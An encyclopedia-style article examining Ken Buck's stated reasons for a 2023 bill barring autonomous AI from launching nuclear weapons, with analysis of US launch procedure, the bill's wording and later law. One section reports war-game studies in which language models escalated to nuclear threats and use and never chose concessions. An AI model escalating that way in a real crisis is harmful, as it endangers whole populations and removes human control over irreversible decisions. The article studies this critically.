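# Ken Buck's stated reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

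## Ken Buck and the bill on AI and nuclear launch

Ken Buck (born 1959) is an American lawyer and Republican politician who represented Colorado's 4th congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 2015 until he resigned in March 2024. In April 2023 he joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing a bill to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from launching nuclear weapons. Buck's public case for the bill is brief. It consists of two sentences in a press release, a television appearance, an interview with a Colorado radio station and some later remarks about AI.

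Buck was a prosecutor before he entered Congress. According to the biography in Voteview's *BUCK, Kenneth Robert (1959-)*, he studied at Princeton and took a law degree at the University of Wyoming. He then worked for the House committee that investigated covert arms deals with Iran, and spent fifteen years as a federal attorney. He was district attorney of Weld County, Colorado, from 2005 to 2014, and lost a race for the US Senate in 2010. In the House he was known for conservative votes and for opposing the power of large technology companies. The Conference Board's *Congressman Ken Buck* lists him as the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee, and Axios called him a rare House Republican who worked with Democrats on antitrust. He served on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees and did not specialize in nuclear weapons, though he had a seat on the Foreign Affairs subcommittee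 for Asia, the Pacific and nonproliferation.

Buck did not explain his resignation in his letters of 12 March 2024, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Resignation from the House of Representatives* (2024). ABC News, in *Boebert will likely fill the House seat vacated by congressman*, attributed his departure to frustration that part of his party was devoted to Donald Trump. He now writes a syndicated column, and Creators' *Ken Buck* page had new columns as late as October 2026.

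Lieu had the idea for the bill. He approached Buck on the House floor and asked whether he would be interested in a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, according to a Colorado Public Radio story in The Durango Herald. The two already knew each other because both had entered Congress in 2015 and each had been president of his party's freshman class. Lieu was the one with a technical background. His office's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes him as "a recovering computer science major".

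According to the official text of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, Lieu introduced the bill in the House (H.R. 2894) on 26 April 2023, and Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cosponsored it from that day. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version (S. 1394) on 1 May, with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders as cosponsors. The joint press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, simplifies this by describing four members as introducing the bill together. Buck is the only Republican among the seven members named on the two versions. Neither version became law, and the bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, marks it as defunct.

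Buck endorsed the bill, but nothing on record suggests that he drafted it, so its findings and definitions are good evidence of what he was willing to support and much weaker evidence of why.

### How the United States orders a nuclear launch

The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research office). He does not need the agreement of his generals or Congress, and neither can overrule him. Officers have to follow an order only if it is lawful, so they might question one that seemed to break the laws of armed conflict. But the service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The arrangement rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, though Knight-Boyle (2025) argues in *All the King's Weapons*, her study for the Federation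 of American Scientists, that it grew largely out of policy tradition. She dates its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper.

Knight-Boyle describes what would happen if a hostile country fired missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to military command centres in Colorado Springs, Omaha and the Pentagon. Warning teams there would judge how confident they were that the attack was real. Some minutes later, ground radars could confirm or correct the satellite readings. The radars are valuable because they are independent of the satellites, so a fault that causes a false reading from an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause the same error in a radar.

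If the teams are confident enough, the officers bring the president into an emergency conference with his advisers. The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably brief him on his options. These are in a book of prepared strike plans kept in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. The president can pick a plan, ask for a different one if time allows, or wait. To give an order, he must first prove his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit", but the code does not itself launch any weapons.

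The Pentagon's command centre can then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and send it to the launch crews in as little as a minute. The crews check the message against codes from a locked safe. For land-based missiles, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together to cast one vote to launch. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles and two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch even if the other three crews refused. Land-based missiles could leave within about two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about fifteen, and none can be recalled after launch.

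Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines close to the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites some analysts who estimate that, after subtracting the time for detection and mechanical steps, a president who wanted to fire before the attack landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president can also order a nuclear strike when no missile is in the air, and would then have much more time.

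Machines already do much of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of about 250 ground, air and space systems in the network that supports the president's decision. But officers judge the warning, the president chooses whether to strike and with which plan, and crews turn the keys. Lieu's bill addressed the possibility of a machine one day replacing some or all of these people.

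### The policy in force in 2023

When Lieu and Buck introduced the bill, the government had already promised to keep people in these roles. The promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, then the government's latest periodic statement of nuclear weapons policy. "In all cases", the Department wrote, the United States would maintain "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". A human in the loop is a person who must take part in a decision before a system can act on it.

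The promise is broad, because "executing" a decision covers the people who send the order and turn the keys, and "informing" one seems to cover the people who tell the president whether an attack is under way. The sentence ends a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches, in which the Department also wrote that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. That suggests more time than the ten-minute estimate, but the two are compatible. The estimate applies to a president who wants to fire before enemy warheads land, and the Department's position is that US forces can absorb a first attack and still respond, so the president does not have to fire that soon.

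The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2019, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, and the commission had earlier asked for a more explicit statement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, recommended that the government "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize" the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the statement to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review and to rule out AI-enabled and autonomous systems by name.

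The commissioners' reasons mostly concerned other countries. If Russia and China feared a surprise strike by an American machine, they might build risky automatic systems of their own. A public American promise could lower that fear and make it easier to ask them for the same promise. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but thought them useful because a government that trusts its rivals not to automate has less reason to do so itself. They did not object to military AI in general. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons and wrote in a footnote that AI should help with early warning and with weeding out false detections.

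### What the bill would have done

The sponsors presented the bill as a way to write the Pentagon's policy into law and carry out the commission's recommendation. After the title section, the bill lists nine findings, which are statements of fact and opinion that explain why Congress is acting.

Three of the findings record official positions: the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, the commission's recommendation, and a State Department declaration of February 2023 in favour of human control over nuclear decisions. Another three concern the law of war and lead up to the claim that "human control and human legal judgment are essential" if nuclear command is to comply with it. The remaining findings include the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, a quotation from Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, who argued that robots lack "compassion, empathy, mercy,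 and judgment", and a list of the effects of a large nuclear war, from firestorms to agricultural failure. No finding describes an American or foreign plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The sponsors were guarding against a future change of policy, and said so openly in the press release.

The bill then sets out a "sense of Congress", a statement of Congress's opinion that creates no legal duty. The opinion is that nuclear weapons systems outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law, and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

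The binding part is section 4, and it works through money. No federal funds, in any year, could go towards using an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control" for either of two acts:

1. launching a nuclear weapon; or
2. selecting or engaging targets for the purposes of launching one.

Congress controls federal spending, so it commonly restricts the executive branch by banning funding for an activity. The ban in this bill applies to the *use* of such a system. On a plain reading, the Pentagon could still have paid to research or even build one.

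The scope of the ban then depends largely on two definitions. The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, which defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The bill refers to the directive as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by changing the definition. "Meaningful human control" means human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and also of the time, location and manner of use. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the body of section 4, so the definition would determine whether the ban covered a system, whether that system was a crude automatic trigger with no AI or a very advanced AI system.

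The ban would cover, for example, a system that reads satellite and radar data, concludes that missiles are on their way, picks a strike plan and sends the launch codes directly to the missiles. Once an officer switched it on at the start of a crisis, it would select and engage targets without further action by an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapons system. It would not be under meaningful human control, because no person would control which targets it hit or when. Using it would involve both of the forbidden acts.

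If the officer has a button that stops the launch, the system is still autonomous, because the Pentagon's definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. It is harder to tell whether the system is under meaningful human control. The power to stop a strike gives the officer some control over it, but not obviously over the choice of targets or the timing, and the bill contains no definition of "control" that would settle the question. A strict reader would say the ban still applies, though a Pentagon lawyer might well disagree.

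An AI program that only gives warning would fall outside the ban. Suppose it compares the infrared and radar signals and gives the officers in Omaha a 95 per cent probability of attack. They pass this on, and the president chooses whether and how to respond. The program selects no targets and fires nothing, so it is not a weapons system as the bill defines one, however sophisticated it is. This is close to what the commissioners recommended in their footnote. Software that merely suggested targets to human planners would probably fall outside the ban as well, because the definition covers only systems that can engage targets as well as select them. In the warning case, though, the president might have less than ten minutes to act on the program's figure, and section 4 would not limit how far he or his officers relied on it.

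## Why Buck said a human must decide

Buck gave his reasons for the bill on three occasions in the spring of 2023. The most careful version is the written one, in a joint press release of 26 April that Framingham Source reprinted. He said that military use of AI "can be appropriate for enhancing national security purposes", but that using it to deploy nuclear weapons "without a human chain of command and control" was "reckless, dangerous" and should be illegal. He said he was proud to cosponsor a bill that would give "human beings, not machines" the last word on the "most critical and sensitive military decisions". Colorado Pols' *Buck Co-Sponsors Anti-Skynet Bill And We're Okay With That* (2023) reports that Buck's own office also sent out the release, so he did more than add a quote to Lieu's announcement.

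Buck thus accepted military AI in general and objected to one use of it, much as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had done. He and Lieu later discussed how AI could assist the military on a Fox News Radio podcast. His closing phrase in the release covers more than the bill does. Many critical and sensitive military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons, such as whether to shoot down an airliner that hijackers may have seized, and the bill would not have applied to them. Buck did not say whether he wanted a human to have the final say in those decisions too.

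Two days later, Buck said on television that "AI is here" and that Congress "hasn't been really looking at the issue for a long time", Fox News reported. He wanted "a human in this process of launching a nuclear weapon", and he brought up science-fiction films in which "the world is out of control because AI is taken over". His complaint about Congress is a reason for lawmakers to study AI, but not a reason for any particular rule about missiles.

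In May he mentioned the films again to Colorado Public Radio, whose story The Durango Herald carried. He said the bill was important for preventing "accidents in the use of nuclear weapons" and for having humans "making responsible decisions". He thought it made sense to have a human, and "probably more than one, to make these decisions".

### Reliability, responsibility and gravity

Buck gave three reasons in these remarks, though he did not separate them. His concern about accidents is about reliability, because a machine might launch when it should not. His references to the chain of command and "responsible decisions" are about responsibility, the idea that a decision to launch should belong to a person. He also appealed to the gravity of nuclear use when he spoke of the most critical decisions.

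Buck gave very little detail about each reason. He did not explain how an AI system would cause an accident, whether through bad sensor data, a software fault, a hacker or a situation unlike anything in its training. He also did not say whether his point about responsibility was that people decide more sensibly than machines or that somebody has to answer for the result. The word "accountability" comes not from Buck but from Ted Lieu's office, which wrote that such a decision needs "meaningful human input and accountability".

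Buck mostly took the gravity of a launch decision for granted, but it matters more to his position than he acknowledged, because it explains why he would allow AI elsewhere in the military. An army might accept a supply program that fails once in ten thousand orders, but nobody would accept that rate for nuclear launches, since the missiles cannot be recalled. Kai Bird, a biographer of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, put this more directly when he endorsed the bill, calling the technology "too dangerous to gamble with" in a statement quoted by Fox News.

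The gravity of a nuclear launch decision does not by itself justify giving humans the final say, because a president's mistake would be as disastrous as a machine's. Buck also needs one of his other reasons, either that a person working with machines makes fewer fatal mistakes than a machine alone, or that a decision this grave requires someone who can be held accountable for it.

The films do not fill the gap. They vividly depict losing control, but usually to a machine that seizes power against its makers' wishes. The bill works by denying money to the Pentagon, which could stop officials from handing a launch decision to a machine but would do little to stop a machine from taking that decision itself.

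### What his co-sponsors argued

In the press release, Markey said he wanted people in the loop for "life or death decisions to use deadly force" in general, and especially for the most dangerous weapons. Lieu said that AI was moving fast, that its future role was unclear, and that Congress owed later generations some foresight. He also made the stronger claim that AI "can never be a substitute for human judgment" in launching nuclear weapons. The bill's findings also cite the laws of war and claim that robots lack compassion.

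In his three statements, Buck did not mention humanitarian law or compassion, and he made no claim about what machines can never do. He may have found those arguments unpersuasive, or he may have left them out because he had only two sentences and a few minutes of airtime. He cosponsored the findings, so his silence is weak evidence that he disagreed with them.

The difference would matter if AI became much more reliable, because the argument from accidents would weaken. A program might one day misread radar data less often than a tired officer. Lieu's "never" and the finding about compassion would still hold, but Buck's case would then rest on responsibility, the reason he explained least.

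### The 36 per cent figure

The closest thing to evidence in any of these appearances was a figure of 36 per cent, the share of a group of researchers who thought it plausible that AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. It came up in the Fox interview as if it were the probability of such a catastrophe, though a written Fox News report described it as a share of researchers.

The press got the number from Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023), an annual study of trends in AI that came out on 3 April, less than four weeks before the interview. IEEE Spectrum explained that the Stanford team had taken it from a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey, which ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared.

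Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that the decisions of AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed. Their answers don't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, because someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could agree with the statement, as could someone who put it at one in two.

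The question also mentions nuclear war only to indicate the size of a catastrophe, so a respondent worried about an engineered pandemic could have agreed without thinking about missiles. This is easy to miss because Michael and colleagues labeled the question "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" in their write-up, though respondents never saw that label.

The sample was small and somewhat skewed. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues counted the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of these respondents, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. But some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war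 was too extreme a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues therefore think that 36 per cent understates how many researchers were seriously concerned.

When described correctly, the figure supports Buck's complaint that Congress had neglected AI, but it gives very little support to a rule about who launches nuclear weapons.

### Would a person catch the machine's mistake?

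Buck's point about accidents assumes that a person with the final say would stop a launch that a machine had ordered by mistake. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, famously did something like this in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, while he was the duty officer, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the ground radars showed nothing, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. He was right, as the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

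Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. But an automatic system that relied only on the satellites might have launched them, so the case partly supports Buck's argument.

However, Petrov did not have the final say. His job was to judge the warning, as the officers in Omaha and Colorado Springs do in the American system. If he had judged it wrongly, the leader with the final say would have had minutes to decide, based on a false report. The funding ban in Lieu's bill would not protect a post like Petrov's, because it does not cover programs that only give warning, though the Pentagon's 2022 policy seems to cover such a post.

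Petrov's check also worked for reasons that better software could remove. He could compare the satellite warning with radar data, whereas an officer who receives one combined figure from an AI program may have nothing to compare it with. Petrov also distrusted the system. An officer whose program has been right a thousand times has good reason to trust it, but that trust becomes dangerous when the program is wrong. Every Cold War warning of a nuclear missile attack turned out to be false, so an officer who always blamed the machine would have been right each time, but he would also have dismissed a warning of a real attack.

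Slovic and Lin (2026) raise a similar worry about present-day systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that AI could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. In that kind of failure, a human still gives the order, so a war could start even if Buck's rule were followed.

Having a human make the final decision gives some protection against error. How much depends on what that person can see, how long they have to decide and whether they are willing to disbelieve the machine, none of which Buck addressed.

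### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Buck offered no evidence that AI would handle a nuclear crisis badly, and little existed in early 2023. More recent evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

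Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but a random "accident" built into the game escalated it to full strategic war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is worrying because a president may have only ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

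The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to nuclear signalling, which means threats and alerts. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent both for games in which the two sides signalled to each other and for games with tactical use. His category of tactical use includes every action above a certain point on the scale, and two of those actions are only threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without anyone detonating a weapon.

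The set-up also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory. In one scenario the models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Human players might well have fired too, but Payne had none for comparison. He concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical confidence in every finding, and he expected newer models, which might behave differently, to replace these soon.

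In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such war games provide data about language models but little evidence of how humans would behave in a crisis. This limitation matters little for Buck's purposes, since he needed to know how the machine behaves. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own war game between AI players, think the cause is still unknown.

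A larger study found much lower numbers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, in many versions, and asked them to recommend one of five responses. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

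Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts a whole game if either side launches even one nuclear strike. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If players chose a nuclear strike at random just 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. That is well below 95 per cent, and the pressure in Payne's scenarios probably accounts for much of the rest.

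The models' inconsistency may be the most useful result for Buck. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Some variation was to be expected, because they shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness. Even so, it is hard to certify a system for nuclear launch decisions when it may answer the same question differently on the next attempt.

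These results support keeping today's language models away from launch decisions, which almost nobody disputes. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne told Axios, though he added that they already advise human strategists. So humans already have the final say, and the open question is again how much they rely on the models' advice.

### The case for taking the human out

Buck called nuclear use without a human chain of command reckless, but he did not answer the argument that automation could help deter an attack. An enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate when doing so risks the destruction of more American cities. If a machine were certain to retaliate, the enemy would have less reason for doubt and might be less likely to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and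 Payne summarizes their earlier experiments as suggesting that automated threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control.

The same feature makes such a machine dangerous during a false alarm like the one Petrov faced. Whether automation is reckless therefore depends on how likely false alarms are and how much deterrence automation would add. Buck's instinct seems right to the extent that the United States can absorb a first attack and still respond, because it then gains little from an automatic trigger and still risks a mistaken launch. Buck did not make that argument himself.

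### Who answers, and how many decide

If Buck meant that someone must answer for a launch, a critic could reply that someone always would, because the officials who installed a machine would be responsible for any launch it made. Some respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey argued similarly. They objected to saying that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose the training data, the design and whether to deploy the system.

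That seems true but unsatisfying, because those officials would have acted years earlier, without knowing anything about the crisis, and each could blame the others. A president who gives the order knows the circumstances and cannot easily blame someone else. This is probably the best version of Buck's second reason, and unlike the argument from accidents, it does not depend on the machine making worse decisions. But having someone who can answer for a launch does not guarantee a "responsible" decision in the ordinary sense of a sensible one, because that person may still order a terrible launch.

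Buck said there should be "probably more than one" human, which would help with that because a second person might refuse. But the bill requires only one, and in American practice the president alone can order a launch.

Buck may have been thinking of the chain of command from his press release, in which several people already take part: advisers, commanders and pairs of officers who turn keys. But he spoke of people who "make these decisions", and the officers with the keys carry out a decision that one person has made. To require a second decision-maker, Congress would have had to limit the president's own authority, which Buck did not propose in any of his three statements.

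## Why Buck wanted a law and not only a Pentagon policy

The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop, but Buck wanted Congress to make that a legal requirement. "Some future administration could change a policy," he told Colorado Public Radio in a May 2023 interview carried by The Durango Herald, but "they can't change a law without coming to Congress." For that reason, he said, the sponsors had "really focused on making sure that this was a law".

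In steps, the argument is:

1. A human should make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, whoever is president.
2. In 2023 only a policy of the executive branch required this, and a later administration could change that policy by itself.
3. No administration can change a law without Congress.
4. So Congress should turn the requirement into a law.

The first step in Buck's argument depends on his other reasons. The second and third are plainly true. The promise was in a Nuclear Posture Review, and a later administration can leave it out of a new review.

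The same reasoning would justify turning every sensible Pentagon policy into a law, but officials need to adjust most policies from time to time, and laws are slow to amend. Buck could have replied that flexibility matters very little here, because it is hard to think of a routine reason to hand a launch decision to a machine at short notice. Under a law, a president who came to believe that deterrence required an automatic trigger would have to persuade Congress first, which is what Buck wanted.

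How much protection a law gives depends on Congress. John Garamendi, a California Democrat who later cosponsored the bill, argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that lawmakers have become too deferential to military leaders on nuclear weapons and have neglected to hold public hearings on major failures. A Congress like that might approve whatever the administration asked for. Still, both chambers would have to vote to change the law, which is harder than issuing a new edition of a Pentagon document.

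### The objection that the Pentagon already forbade it

The obvious objection is that the bill was redundant. The subheading of Adi Robertson's article in The Verge read "Yes, this is already banned", but the article also said there were "logical reasons to affirm the policy". Thalen, in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, asked whether the effort was paranoia, a necessary safeguard or "an exercise in futility". Kasperowicz (2023), in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, reported that senior military leaders said they already followed the rule. His evidence is thin because he cites AI advisers at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and they were talking about tactical decisions.

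The objection that a Pentagon policy already existed does not refute Buck's argument, because he was worried about how long the policy would last. But it does make the law less important. The law would have changed very little until some administration wanted to drop the policy, and Buck did not name anyone who did.

Markey told Colorado Public Radio that only the thinnest protections were in place and that he wanted "new protocols". So he thought the bill would strengthen the rule, whereas Buck argued only that it would make the rule last.

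The bill's findings also quote the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government to affirm its policy and "seek similar commitments from Russia and China". A law might do more than a policy to win those commitments, because a rival has more reason to rely on a promise that the next president cannot withdraw alone. Buck did not make this argument in the interview.

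Later events suggest that American presidents can get such commitments from China without a law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control in Lima in November 2024. Congress had not yet passed any law on AI and nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Both agreements are only promises between leaders, and a later leader could abandon them as easily as a new administration could abandon a Pentagon policy.

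### Would the bill have codified the policy?

Supporters often described the bill as codifying a policy, or turning it into law, but that description is only partly right. The trade publication ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the bill would codify the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, praised it for "codifying existing Department of Defense policy".

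The 2022 policy covers the actions that inform a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, as well as those that carry it out. The bill covers only launching and targeting. If Congress had passed the bill and a later administration had then dropped the policy, the Pentagon could still have used automated systems in place of the officers who judge whether an attack is under way.

This gap is awkward for Buck because anyone who doubts that future administrations will keep a human in charge of launching should also doubt that they will keep a human in charge of judging whether a warning is real, as Petrov was in 1983.

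The bill was stricter than the Pentagon's rules in other respects. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill required meaningful human control and spelled out what a human had to control, including the time and place of use.

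The bill also guarded against later changes to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system by using the one in force on the day of enactment. Such changes were a real risk, since the Pentagon had issued a new version of the directive in January 2023, three months before Lieu introduced the bill. The drawback is that if the Pentagon had later widened its definition to cover a new kind of system, the ban would still have used the old one until Congress amended it.

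### How a spending ban binds a president

The 2023 bill denied the president money rather than directly ordering him to do anything. Under the Constitution, the government can spend money only as Congress provides by law. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend funds that Congress has not made available, and an official who knowingly breaks it can be fired or even prosecuted. A spending ban therefore works mostly through the lawyers, budget officers and commanders whom a president needs to carry out his plans. The bill would have let the Pentagon build an automatic launch system, but a commander who put one on duty would have broken the ban by spending money on its crew and electricity.

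Congress has also used spending bans for years to keep presidents from moving detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, but it has to keep renewing them. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which reproduces the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, lists four sections that would extend Guantánamo spending bans again. The 2023 bill applied to money for "any fiscal year", so it would have lasted until Congress repealed it, which fits Buck's wish for a permanent rule.

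But presidents do not always obey spending bans. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law before spending money on such a transfer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but no one was prosecuted. The Pentagon argued that giving notice would have interfered with the president's constitutional duty to protect American lives.

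A president could make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Garamendi quotes Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress can pass the laws needed to carry on a war, except a law that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". People dispute where that exception begins. Congress already makes much of the country's nuclear policy, and Garamendi notes that successive NDAAs have required the president to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles. But a rule about how a launch happens is closer to command of the forces than a law about which weapons the country has.

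The bill's defenders could say that it would have left the president free to strike any target at any time, as long as people controlled the weapons. That answer seems good in most cases, but it is weakest if an attack kills the president and his successors or cuts them off from their forces, because an automatic system might then be the only way to retaliate. A president who wanted such a system could say that Congress had taken away a means of defending the country.

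No court could rule on whether a launch was legal in the ten minutes a president might have to decide. The ban would have had to influence officials earlier, when they were deciding whether to put an automatic system into service.

### What happened to the bill

Buck was optimistic that the House could pass the bill with strong bipartisan support. By the end, it had 26 House sponsors, 21 Democrats and five Republicans, according to the U.S. Congress record. The Republicans were Buck, Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. The bill was bipartisan, but its Republican sponsors were a small share of the party's more than 220 House members.

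The House never voted on the bill. It went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees on the day Lieu introduced it, and the record shows no further action, although Buck sat on Foreign Affairs. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the yearly defence law one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress, so a proposal included in it has a much better chance than a bill on its own. In July 2023 Lieu also offered an amendment to the defence bill that would have required the Pentagon to set up a system ensuring that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". The standalone bill would instead have cut off money.

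Kasperowicz names Ciscomani and Nunn as the amendment's Republican supporters and does not mention Buck. A news report may not list every supporter, so the omission is weak evidence that Buck stayed out of it and no evidence that he had changed his mind. The amendment was one of more than 1,300 that members proposed to that year's NDAA. At the end of 2024, the advocacy group Encode said there had been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems until then, so the amendment evidently did not become law.

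### Section 1638

In December 2024, nine months after Buck resigned, Congress passed the NDAA for fiscal 2025 with a short provision on AI and nuclear weapons. Encode celebrated it as the first such law. The provision, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives in full, begins with a sense of Congress that is fairly favorable to AI. It describes opportunities to strengthen early-warning networks and improve planning, then calls for "particular care" so that AI does not expose the country's most critical weapons to compromise.

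A statement of policy follows. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it mentions three ways in which that could happen:

- through the functioning of weapons systems;
- through the checking of messages from command authorities; and
- through the loss of "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

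The last of these comes closest to Buck's rule. A "positive" human action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a system that fired unless somebody stopped it would violate the principle. The section also covers checking launch messages, which the 2023 bill did not mention, but it does not mention selecting targets.

Supporters of the FY2025 NDAA's section on AI and nuclear weapons have described it in stronger terms than its wording allows. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents it as ensuring that final authorization "remains firmly under human control". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The section does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", and Congress wrote "should",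 not "must", in the statement of policy. Congress did not forbid any particular system, cut off any money or set any penalty.

Section 1638 therefore gives Buck what he asked for only in form. The statement is in a law, so a future administration cannot delete it without going to Congress. But Buck treated law and policy as opposites, and this law only states a policy. If an administration ignored it, it is hard to see what anyone could do beyond complaining. Buck needed a law that forbids something, like the bill he had cosponsored.

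Encode credited Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the provision's champions in Congress. It did not mention Buck.

### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 Congress returned to the idea of an outright ban. The Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro had led to tensions with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lawmakers in both parties became interested in legal limits.

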